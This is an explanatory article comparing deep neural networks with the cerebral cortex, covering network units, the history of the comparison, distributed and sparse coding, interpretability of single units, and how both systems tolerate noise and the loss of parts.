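# Deep neural networks as models of the cerebral cortex

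## What is being compared when a deep network is called a model of cortex?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", by passing numbers through many layers of units that each do simple arithmetic. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick in humans, and it carries out much of perception, language, planning and voluntary movement. Researchers based the first artificial networks on a rough picture of brain cells. Neuroscientists now also use networks that engineers built for practical tasks to predict and explain what cortex does. How far this works depends on which features of the two systems one compares. Using the words "neurons" and "layers" for both makes them sound more alike than they are.

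### The artificial network

The basic element of a network is the unit. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function:

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias and y the output. A common choice for f is rectification, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of −0.1 has a total of 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so its output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 2, the total falls to −0.1 and the output is 0. A negative weight therefore acts like inhibition, because strengthening that input weakens the unit's output.

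Units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. "Deep" means only that there are many layers. The function f is simple, but without it any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and depth would add nothing.

In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. A convolutional layer uses fewer weights because it applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. This produces a map of where a particular feature, such as a vertical edge, occurs. A three-by-three filter has nine weights however large the image is, and a typical layer applies many different filters side by side. Pooling usually follows. A max-pooling layer divides each map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, so an edge can shift slightly within a block without changing the output.

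Attention is the central operation in networks called transformers. The input is a set of elements, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. From each element the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one element's query with every element's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each pairing. It then converts the scores into proportions that sum to one and mixes the values in those proportions. The influence of one position on another therefore depends on the current input, whereas in a convolutional layer it stays fixed once training ends.

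Training changes the weights, and the biases with them, so as to reduce the network's error on its task.

### The cerebral cortex

A neuron is a cell with branching dendrites, which collect input, and an axon, which carries output to other cells through junctions called synapses. The strengths of these synapses correspond to the weights of a network. Neurons signal over distance with spikes, electrical pulses that occur either in full or not at all. Each spike lasts about a millisecond, as Sejnowski (1987) notes in *Open Questions About Computation in Cerebral Cortex*. Excitatory neurons make their targets more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make theirs less likely to.

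Neuron counts for humans are approximate. A usual figure for the cortex is 16 billion, about a fifth of the brain's total, but *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by 100% or more. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the often-repeated whole-brain figure of 86 billion to a study of four brains, and argued that the evidence supports only a range from 61 to 99 billion. Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Of mice and men*, give about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex and 1.18 billion synapses in the same volume of cortex, which works out at tens of thousands of synapses per neuron. They put the inhibitory share at 30% in humans and 12% in mice, so cortex also varies between the species that laboratories study.

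The word "layer" means different things in the cortex and in a deep network. Most of the cortex has six layers of cells, stacked from the surface inwards, which differ in the types of neuron they contain and in where their connections come from and go to. König and Negrello (2026) point out in *The neuroscience of transformers* that the layers of an artificial network are usually collections of identical units, and any difference in what they do comes from the weights learned in training. A network layer corresponds more closely to a whole cortical area than to a layer of cells. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, treats each bundle of convolution, rectification and pooling as an approximation to one visual area.

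Some cortical areas process vision, and others handle hearing, touch or movement. Yet they resemble one another in internal anatomy more than they resemble any other part of the brain. Sejnowski took this as a hint that cortex applies one general style of computation to many kinds of problem, but left open whether the areas are alike in more than anatomy. Much of the interest in networks comes from the hope that areas do share a style of computation, since a good model of one might then help explain the rest.

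Most comparisons concern the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas that supports object recognition. It runs from the primary visual area, V1, through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to basic features such as local contrast. Further along, neurons respond to more complex combinations of features and to larger regions of the visual field, and IT responds to faces and body parts, according to the introduction of *Event-related potentials evoked by passive visuospatial perception in rats and humans*. Activity in IT also distinguishes objects despite changes in their position, size, pose and background. People and macaques can recognise an object shown for less than a tenth of a second. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* calls this ability core object recognition, and most of the early network models were built to match it.

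### How the comparison arose

The unit described above descends from a deliberately simplified model of the neuron. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a neuron either fires or stays silent, and that it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same moment. In their model, one active inhibitory synapse prevents firing, the only delays that matter occur at synapses, and the wiring never changes. They proved that nets of such elements can compute any statement built from "and", "or" and "and not". McCulloch and Pitts knew that real connections change with learning. They showed that a fixed, fictitious net could stand in for a changing one, but added that neither of them took "the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

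In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) added learning. A perceptron unit fires when the sum of its excitatory and inhibitory inputs reaches a threshold, so it follows the formula above with a step in place of rectification. Many of the connections are random, and activity changes how strongly a unit affects the units it connects to. Rosenblatt wanted to illustrate properties of intelligent systems in general and deliberately set aside the particular conditions of any one organism.

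The layout of modern vision networks has a more specific biological source. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 neurons in anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They called 233 of them simple cells. A simple cell's receptive field, the region of the visual field where light can alter its firing, consists of side-by-side excitatory and inhibitory strips. The cell therefore responds best to a bar or edge at one orientation and in one place, and for many of these cells, turning the stimulus by more than five to ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly. The other 70 were complex cells, which also responded best to a particular orientation but were much less sensitive to the bar's exact position. Hubel and Wiesel inferred that a complex cell probably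 collects input from several simple cells that share an orientation and differ slightly in position.

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) turned this inference into a working network. Units called S-cells, after simple cells, detect a feature at one location, and all the S-cells in a given map have the same weights. C-cells, after complex cells, respond strongly whenever at least one of a group of neighbouring S-cells does. The network repeats this pair of layers several times, and its final responses depend on the shape of a pattern and hardly at all on its position. Fukushima acknowledged several biological limitations. The outputs represent firing rates, not individual spikes. Experiments had already contradicted Hubel and Wiesel's original hierarchy, since some complex cells receive input directly from the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. Nobody knew whether real synapses keep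 the same pattern of strengths across positions as they learn, or how they could. The same doubts apply to convolution and pooling, the modern versions of the S-cell and C-cell operations.

In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists took the lead. The Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group published a two-volume book in 1986 which argued that perception, memory and language arise from many simple units exciting and inhibiting one another at the same time. In its opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton acknowledged the "physiological flavor" of such models but said that their own reasons for liking them were psychological and computational. A PDP model of how people form past tenses, one of the book's examples, could therefore succeed even if no one had shown that its units correspond to neurons.

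In 1989 a small convolutional network learned to classify handwritten digits. Interest surged only after 2012, when an eight-layer convolutional network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs that programs had to sort into a thousand categories. The first studies to use such networks to predict recorded activity in the higher visual areas appeared two years later.

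Lindsay takes AlexNet's success to show that the basic features found by Hubel and Wiesel can support real vision, given suitable training and enough data. König and Negrello stress that the decisive factors were size, labelled images and fast hardware, with no gain in biological realism, and they call the link between brain and network in that period largely metaphorical. These readings are compatible, because AlexNet showed that one arrangement of simple parts is sufficient for recognising objects in photographs, and cortex may use a different one. The transformer has since widened the gap between networks and cortex, because its designers did not take attention from cortical anatomy. König and Negrello do propose, as a hypothesis to test, that the cell layers of a small patch of cortex carry out something like attention over the activity of neighbouring patches.

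### Four things "useful model" can mean

Lindsay borrows a distinction between functional models, which need only match a system's outputs for the same inputs, and mechanistic models, whose components also correspond to the system's physical components. Current debates need a finer division, into four separate claims, because much of the evidence concerns activity inside the network, which is neither final output nor physical mechanism.

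| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The network's activity can predict activity recorded in cortex | Accuracy on stimuli that played no part in fitting the prediction |
| Shared representation | Network and cortex encode information in the same way | Whether the two produce similar patterns of activity for the same pairs of stimuli |
| Matching circuits | Parts of the network correspond to identifiable cells, connections or areas | Anatomy, cell types, and the effects of silencing a part |
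| Matching learning | The network's weights change by the process that changes synapses | Measurements of synapses and activity while an animal learns |

Evidence for one of these need not support another. To predict a neuron's responses, researchers usually find the weighted sum of network units that best reproduces them, then test that sum on new images. If fifty of the thousand units in a layer are enough to make the prediction accurate, we can't tell from the score whether the other 950 encode anything that cortex encodes.

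Indefinitely many different circuits can compute the same function. Before deep learning, McCulloch and Pitts proved that a net in which inhibition prevents a neuron from firing can be replaced by one in which inhibition only raises the neuron's threshold, with the same results, though perhaps not at the same time. A network that reproduces what a cortical area computes is therefore one of many candidates for that area's circuit, and only evidence about the circuit itself can narrow them down.

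A resemblance between a network and cortex is weak evidence for the model if the designer built it in. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer in a convolutional network because each unit collects input from a patch of the layer below, so finding the same growth in the ventral stream adds no new evidence for the model. Lindsay's general rule is that matches support a model when nobody engineered them.

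Learning is the easiest part of the comparison to separate from the rest. The neocognitron and AlexNet both repeatedly detect features and pool the results, but they were trained differently. Fukushima showed the neocognitron patterns with no labels and strengthened the inputs of whichever units responded most, while AlexNet learned from labelled photographs by backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. A cortex-like layout evidently doesn't reveal how a system acquired its weights. For the same reason, an objection to how a model learns need not count against its predictions. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to learn by backpropagation, but even if he was right, a network trained that way could still predict how a neuron in IT will respond when the animal sees a new photograph.

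## Do cortex and deep networks both store information as distributed patterns?

In most parallel distributed processing (PDP) models, a word or a face corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many words or faces. Deep networks inherited this arrangement, and the PDP group proposed that the brain might work the same way. How similar the cortex and deep networks are in this respect depends on how many neurons or units take part in each pattern and what each one contributes.

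### From one unit per item to patterns over all of them

Suppose a hundred units, each either on or off, represent animals. In a local code, each animal has its own unit, so the units can represent a hundred animals. Unit 37, for example, comes on only for a dog. In a sparse code, a few units come on together for each animal, and each unit is part of the patterns for many animals. If each pattern uses five units, the code can represent about 75 million animals, because that is how many ways there are to choose five units from a hundred. In a fully distributed code, any combination of on and off units can represent an animal, which allows 2^100 animals, or about 10^30. Roughly half the units are then on for a typical animal, and nobody could identify the animal from one unit.

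Distributed patterns can overlap, which causes two problems that a local code avoids. First, learning about one thing can alter the response to another. In the five-unit code, about three quarters of animal pairs share no active units, but in the fully distributed code, a dog and a trout share about 25 of their 50 active units, so changing the weights from those 25 to learn something about dogs also alters the response to trout. Second, it is hard to represent two things at once. If a dog and a trout appear together in the five-unit code, ten units become active, and if every pattern is in use, 126 different pairs of animals could have produced those ten.

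### Coarse coding and generalisation

One might expect a system that needs precision to use finely tuned units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, another chapter of the 1986 PDP book, showed that the opposite can hold. Take the position of a single dot on a square. A local code cuts the square into tiles with one unit for each, so a hundred units make a ten-by-ten grid, and a dot moving straight across passes through ten distinguishable positions. In a coarse code each unit comes on when the dot is anywhere inside a large circle, and the circles overlap. The pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle, so accuracy depends on how many edges lie in its path. A circle is in the path if its centre is within one radius of it. For n units of radius r in a space of k dimensions, the accuracy a therefore follows

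a ∝ n r^(k−1)

whereas with tiles it grows only as the kth root of n. Scatter a hundred circles over the square, each with a radius one fifth of the square's side, and a path across the middle meets about 40 of them and crosses about 80 edges. That is eight times the accuracy of the tiles. The advantage of wide tuning grows with the number of dimensions: for an edge in three-dimensional space that takes six numbers to describe, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Hinton and colleagues suggested that the large receptive fields in visual cortex might therefore serve to pinpoint features, when most people took them as a step towards ignoring position.

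Coarse coding fails if many dots are present at once. As a rule of thumb, the circles should be about as wide as the spacing between the dots. Neighbouring positions also switch on nearly the same units, so they tend to have nearly the same effect on later processing. Coarse coding is therefore useful only where similar inputs call for similar responses.

Where cortex and deep networks store information as distributed patterns, the overlap between patterns helps them generalise without any extra mechanism. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a distributed code, the new fact changes the weights from the units active for "chimpanzee", many of which are also active for "gorilla". If you then learn that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, opposite changes cancel the effect in the units that all apes share, leaving the fact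 stored in the weights from units specific to chimpanzees. A local code needs a further process to generalise, such as activity spreading from the chimpanzee unit to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues conceded that a local code with spreading activity is hard to tell apart from a distributed one, since many units end up active in both.

They also calculated what overlap costs when similar inputs need unrelated responses, as with the spelling and meaning of words. In their example a middle layer sits between letters and features of meaning, and each middle unit responds to a set of w words. A feature of meaning comes on only if all u of the active middle units support it. If a fraction p of all words have a given feature, the chance that it comes on for a word that lacks it is

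f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

If each word activates ten middle units, each unit is shared by twenty words, and one word in a hundred has the feature, f is about 0.000000025. If one word in ten has the feature, f rises to about 0.23. Sharing each unit among many words therefore does almost no harm as long as the features to be read out are rare.

### What recordings from cortex show

The best-known argument for sparse coding concerns V1. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to rebuild small patches of natural photographs by adding up learned features, with a penalty for using many features at once. It learned short edges at particular places and orientations, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. This shows that a sparse code for natural scenes would need cells of roughly the kind V1 has, though V1 may have acquired them another way. In 2000 William Vinje and Jack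 Gallant found direct evidence that V1 neurons in awake monkeys fired more selectively when a natural scene also filled the area around the receptive field.

Faces are the clearest case in IT. Le Chang and Doris Tsao described faces by 50 numbers, half for shape and half for features such as skin texture, and generated 2,000 faces from them, according to The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*. In macaques, the firing rate of each face cell rose steadily along one axis of this space. Such a cell responds equally to many different people, so identity can be read only from many cells together. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a similar arrangement in V4, where many neurons have graded responses along an axis from their least to their most activating image. The name "face cell" may be too specific, since these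 neurons also respond partly to clocks, fruits and single eyes, as Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) note in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*.

Distributed storage is compatible with the existence of small regions devoted to faces. Hinton and colleagues had already described their scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", meaning that different kinds of content have separate modules, and each module uses distributed patterns.

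However, the axes can change during a response. Benna, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that in two of the face regions they recorded from, the axis for familiar faces turned away from the one for unfamiliar faces late in the response. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) reports recordings in which face cells responded at first to images of any object and then switched rapidly to faces alone. In a standard vision network, by contrast, the tuning of each unit stays the same throughout.

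Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory, often respond to combinations of conditions, a property called mixed selectivity. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported finding it in many neurons recorded from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. A neuron might respond to a certain picture only if it came second, and only in one version of the task. The population's activity varied in many independent ways when the monkeys answered correctly, and in fewer when they made mistakes.

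An example from Hinton and colleagues shows why mixtures help. Suppose a unit must turn on for the words "wig" and "leg" but not for the non-words "weg" and "lig", and each of its inputs signals one letter. No weights can do this, because the totals for "wig" and "leg" have the same sum as the totals for "weg" and "lig", so the words can't both be above the threshold while the non-words are both below it. Adding one input for "w followed by i" and another for "l followed by e" solves the problem. A neuron with mixed selectivity acts like one of these added inputs, and a population with many different mixtures lets later neurons pick out many combinations by adding up their inputs.

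### Cells that seem to stand for one person

The apparent exception is in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the amygdala. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from neurons there in people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. One cell responded to different photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. Cao (2025) contrasts these cells, which fire for many different images of one person whatever the pose or lighting, with the axis code.

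Concept cells are highly selective, but the way researchers found them suggests that they are not a local code. A team can show a patient perhaps a hundred pictures and record from a tiny fraction of the cells. If only one cell responded to each person pictured, the team would almost certainly miss it. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about half a per cent of cells in the region respond to any given item. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 things, so each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. This is a sparse code, much sparser than one with five active units in a hundred.

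The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued since 2009 that this reasoning refutes only a caricature of local coding. He calls a code local if you can tell what a cell stands for from its activity alone. Such a code can have many cells for the same item, and a cell can respond weakly to similar items, as the "dog" unit in some models of reading does to "fog". Bowers and colleagues later argued that local codes also serve a computational purpose, because they avoid the ambiguity of overlapping patterns. Networks that they trained to hold one word at a time learned distributed codes, while networks that had to hold several words at once developed units for single words.

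This defence shows that selective cells and weak responses to similar things fit a local code. It is weaker against Waydo's estimate, because a cell that responds strongly to dozens of unrelated people and places would not be local even by Bowers's definition. But that estimate is an extrapolation, and no one can test a cell with everything a person knows. Concept cells also provide little evidence about the ventral stream. The hippocampus and amygdala lie outside the six-layered cortex that most network models describe, and the code seems to change between the ventral stream and these regions. *A neural computational framework for visual object coding in the human brain* reports that visual cortex codes objects along axes, while medial temporal cells respond to objects that fall within one region of the space those axes define.

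### More features than units

In artificial networks, superposition extends distributed coding by representing more features than there are units. Suppose each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity patterns, meaning a particular mixture of unit activities. A layer with a thousand units has only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but enormously many that are nearly so. The network can use these for the extra features, with some interference between them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that had to store 400 features in 30 units. Superposition works when few features are present at once, the same condition that kept errors rare in the spelling example.

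If real networks do this on a large scale, single units should respond to arbitrary mixtures of features, and some seemed to. A famous unit in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Nguyen, McLean and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, concluded that single units are not a natural basis for human understanding of a network. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of rarely active features.

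Work from 2026 has found single units much easier to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its units as with features from an autoencoder. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) went further and argued that the field had misread its original examples, including one that Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata's preliminary audits of a large language model counted each unit's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Apparent mixtures often made sense in light of how the unit had developed during training. One unit detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata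 cautions that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a unit adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One unit added the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the text concerned John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerned who wrote one of the Gospels. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Yet they usually had to change many units to make the model get a fact wrong.

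So units can be readable even when the code is distributed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in a language model each time it processed text, and its error measure rose by only 2.9%. The remaining 7.8% is close to the five-in-a-hundred code and still includes hundreds of units acting together in each layer. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units for each word or word fragment but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. These networks have sparse distributed codes whose parts mostly have describable roles. This also describes much of what physiologists find in the ventral stream.

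### Whether individual units match individual neurons

Neurons and network units can have describable roles without having the same ones. If each image is plotted as a point in a space with one axis per unit, rotating the axes doesn't change the distance between any two points. RSA depends only on these distances, so it gives the same result whether the axes are the network's own or a random rotation of them. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether the original axes are special. They paired each neuron or unit in one system with the single unit in the other whose responses were most similar, then measured how well the pairs agreed on stimuli not used for the pairing. If the axes were arbitrary, randomly rotating them would not change this agreement.

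The choice of axes did make a difference. The axes agreed between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brain systems that handle the same sense. Khosla and colleagues also found that the axes brains and networks use require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and improve generalisation. Their measure separated models that standard comparisons had scored as about equally brain-like.

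For language the match is much weaker. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 12 language models and to functional MRI recordings of people reading sentences. Pairing each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, with its best unit gave average correlations of 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments. Randomly rotating the models' axes reduced these to 0.054 and 0.052. The drop was tiny but appeared in every model in both experiments, and the best possible rotation gave higher correlations than the models' own axes. De Varda and colleagues note that in vision and hearing the original axes come much closer to the best possible. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a match between a voxel and a unit does not show that any neuron behaves like that unit.

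Biological importance can't fully explain why systems that developed separately agree on axes. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that units selective for categories such as faces and food also develop in networks, for which these categories have no biological importance. The paper proposes that the agreement comes from the simple function each unit applies to its total input. Rectification acts on each unit separately, so it treats the network's own axes differently from any mixture of them, and there is a theorem that under such conditions networks trained on the same hard task tend to converge unit by unit. Training also matters, since the advantage of the original axes in the language models was close to zero before training and grew during it.

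In other areas, the tuning does not match. Neurons in MSTd, a motion area, respond to the patterns of visual movement that arise as an animal moves, and they typically prefer one direction of rotation. In *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, units in several networks trained for accuracy each preferred several directions. Networks restricted to nonnegative values matched MSTd more closely.

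### How much a shared distributed code proves

The fact that cortex and deep networks both use distributed codes is, by itself, weak evidence that they compute in similar ways. The eye has three types of cone cell, each sensitive to a broad range of wavelengths, and it encodes colour as the pattern of responses across all three. A digital camera encodes colour in much the same way, with red, green and blue filters, but this doesn't show that cameras compute as brains do. Any system that has to tell many things apart with limited parts has a reason to use a distributed code, so we should expect one in both cortex and deep networks even if they had nothing else in common.

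Agreement between cortex and deep networks on particular features or axes is better evidence that they share representations. There is a fair amount of this evidence in vision, but some of it is less independent than it looks. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* found axis coding at 41% of visually responsive recording sites in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right, but it defined the axes using visual features from a deep network. The network's features can therefore describe those responses, but other features might describe them equally well.

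We also can't use shared features to identify the right model of cortex if nearly every network has them. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) broke down the representations of 162 vision models into a small set of dimensions and counted how often each reappeared. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions better predicted both macaque IT activity and human similarity judgements. But differences in architecture, training objective, data, size and performance did not explain why the shared dimensions arose. Their presence in cortex is therefore not evidence for convolution, attention or any particular way of learning. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) treats convergence as the default and looks for differences between brains and networks.

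The shared part may also be small. Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, found that 1–3% of a language model's dimensions predicted brain responses to speech as well as the whole model did. The remaining dimensions may have counterparts in the brain that noisy recordings hide, but the prediction score is no evidence that they do. In vision, a network trained on a single task can model all three major pathways in high-level visual cortex surprisingly well, yet *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* found clearly different components in each, including ones for faces, places, bodies, text and food in the ventral stream. A comparison that rates one network as a good fit to all three pathways therefore misses much of what distinguishes them.

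## Do both keep working when parts are lost or the input is noisy?

One wrong instruction can stop a conventional computer program, whereas people can read smudged handwriting and keep most of their abilities as they slowly lose neurons with age. The PDP group argued that the performance of networks of simple units also falls gradually as conditions get worse, a property they called graceful degradation. The term covers three abilities: tolerating bad input, such as a blurred photograph; tolerating internal noise, such as a neuron that fires a few extra spikes; and tolerating the loss of parts. A system can have one without the others.

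### The Jets and the Sharks

McClelland and colleagues in the PDP group illustrated this with a small network that stores facts about 27 members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Some units stand for properties: gang, age group, schooling, marital status, occupation and name. Each person has one "instance unit", with two-way excitatory connections to the units for that person's properties. Units for incompatible properties, such as "single" and "married", inhibit each other, and so do the instance units.

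To find out who is a Shark in his twenties, you switch on the units for "Shark" and "20s". Only Ken fits both, so his instance unit receives the most input, suppresses the competing instance units and turns on the units for his name and other properties. The network still retrieves Ken if you describe him as a single Shark in his twenties who is a burglar and went to college. He only finished high school, but he matches four of the five details and nobody else matches more than three. An error prevents retrieval only if it makes someone else fit at least as well. If the description is correct except that it lists Ken as a bookie, he ties with Neal, a Shark in his thirties, and Pete, a Jet.

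The network therefore tolerates bad input even though it uses one dedicated unit for each person instead of a distributed code. But it can't tolerate the loss of that unit. If you delete Ken's instance unit, nothing links his name to his other properties, and switching on "Shark" and "20s" partly activates the units for many people who fit one or the other.

Yet if you tested the damaged network on all 27 people, its score would drop by less than 4%. Deleting the instance units one by one would lower the score in small, even steps. On a graph this would look like graceful degradation, although the network loses one person completely at each step. You can't tell from an average score whether a system has lost a few items entirely or become slightly worse at every item.

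### Why redundancy helps

Suppose N units all signal the same quantity, such as the speed of a moving object, and each adds its own random error of typical size σ. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel when you average the units, and the typical error of the average is

error = σ / √N

With a hundred units, the error is a tenth of what it would be with one. Losing 20% of the units multiplies the error by 1/√0.8, an increase of about 12%. Losing half increases it by 41%. In 1997 Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated that people lose about a tenth of their cortical neurons between the ages of 20 and 90. By this calculation, random loss on that scale would raise the error by only 5%.

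The same spare units protect against both internal noise and lost parts. A hundred copies of Ken's unit would protect the representation of Ken as well as a distributed code would, but a distributed code needs fewer units because those that take part in many patterns can provide spare capacity for all of them.

In cortex, however, the errors are not independent. Ehud Zohary and colleagues reported in 1994 that the noise in pairs of neurons in MT, a motion area of monkey cortex, had an average correlation of 0.12. If every pair in a pool of a thousand neurons has a correlation of 0.1, the error of the average is ten times what it would be with independent noise. Losing 200 of the thousand then raises the error by only 0.1%, so a population can be robust simply because many of its neurons add almost nothing to its accuracy.

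The calculation also assumes that the next stage divides its total input by the number of units still working. If the next stage has fixed weights instead, losing 20% of the units makes its total about 20% too small. This matters if the total has to reach a fixed threshold, but not if the outcome depends on which of several totals is largest and they all shrink equally.

### Deleting parts of deep networks

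Vision networks usually cope well with the loss of random units. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues found that, as they deleted units, networks that had learned real categories lost accuracy more slowly than networks that had memorised images with random labels. In the same year, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that deleting one unit barely changed a network's overall accuracy but could badly damage its performance on a few categories.

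Deep networks tolerate noisy images less well. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on clean photographs lost accuracy faster than people did as visual noise increased. Networks trained on one kind of noise did better than people on that kind, but they could still fail on another kind that looks much the same to a person. Even a network that copes with random noise can misclassify an adversarial image, which someone has altered with tiny, deliberately chosen changes.

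The most thorough deletion experiments have used language models. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next word or word fragment. The middle layers were the most dispensable, but deleting the first layer ruined every model. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

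Much of this tolerance probably comes from skip connections. Each layer in these models adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network, so deleting a layer removes only one contribution. Lad and colleagues also suggest that several layers do overlapping work and that later layers may correct the errors of earlier ones. Engineers chose skip connections for practical reasons, so the robustness they provide is weak evidence that these models resemble cortex.

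### When a few weights are critical

Deleting a single weight from a language model usually does no harm, but there are exceptions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting one weight out of about seven billion left Llama-7B unable to produce meaningful text. Apple, whose researchers did the work, reports that deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the critical one, did little damage.

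Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by deleting between one and six weights from each. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 13 is as bad as guessing among 13 equally likely words. Deleting two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000.

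Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for critical units. They added noise to a model's input, ranked the units by how much their activity changed, and silenced them from the top of the list until the model collapsed. Across 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 units. Silencing three units in the 72-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,400 and reduced its scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming to zero. Silencing up to a thousand randomly chosen units in this model and two others of similar size caused only a gradual decline.

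The collapse was also abrupt. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical units. Silencing any three of them raised its perplexity from 18 to at most 25, but silencing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a tightly coupled circuit that fails as a whole. But any one of the four units was nearly enough by itself, so they might equally be backups for one another, in which case performance would barely drop until the last one was lost.

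Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how a few parts of a language model can matter so much. For a few words only, one or two blocks near the start of the model add enormous values to a few entries in the running total that every block adds to. Skip connections carry these values through most of the network until late blocks cancel them. Before each block, the network rescales the total to a standard size, which shrinks the other entries for those words almost to nothing. Later blocks therefore receive nearly the same input from those words whatever the text is about.

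The network can use this constant input like an extra stored parameter. For example, many attention calculations put most of their attention on these words, which researchers call attention sinks. Because the proportions in each calculation must sum to one, this limits how much it draws from the rest of the text. Critical weights help create the enormous values, so deleting those weights removes a constant that nearly all later layers rely on.

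Sun and colleagues could suppress either the enormous values or the attention sinks by changing a model's design, without making it worse at predicting text. If the enormous values cause the fragility, then the fragility is a side effect of common design choices and isn't necessary for handling language.

The critical weights also don't seem to hold the model's knowledge by themselves. When Subramanian and colleagues retrained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, up to 8,192 of them, its accuracy on school science questions fell to chance. Retraining 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised its accuracy from 61% to 64%.

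### Whether newer models are less fragile

Many recent language models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. Wesel (2025) argued in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the company Ceramic's website, that this design spreads influence more evenly. When Wesel deleted weights suspected of being critical from several such models, only Qwen3 stopped producing coherent text.

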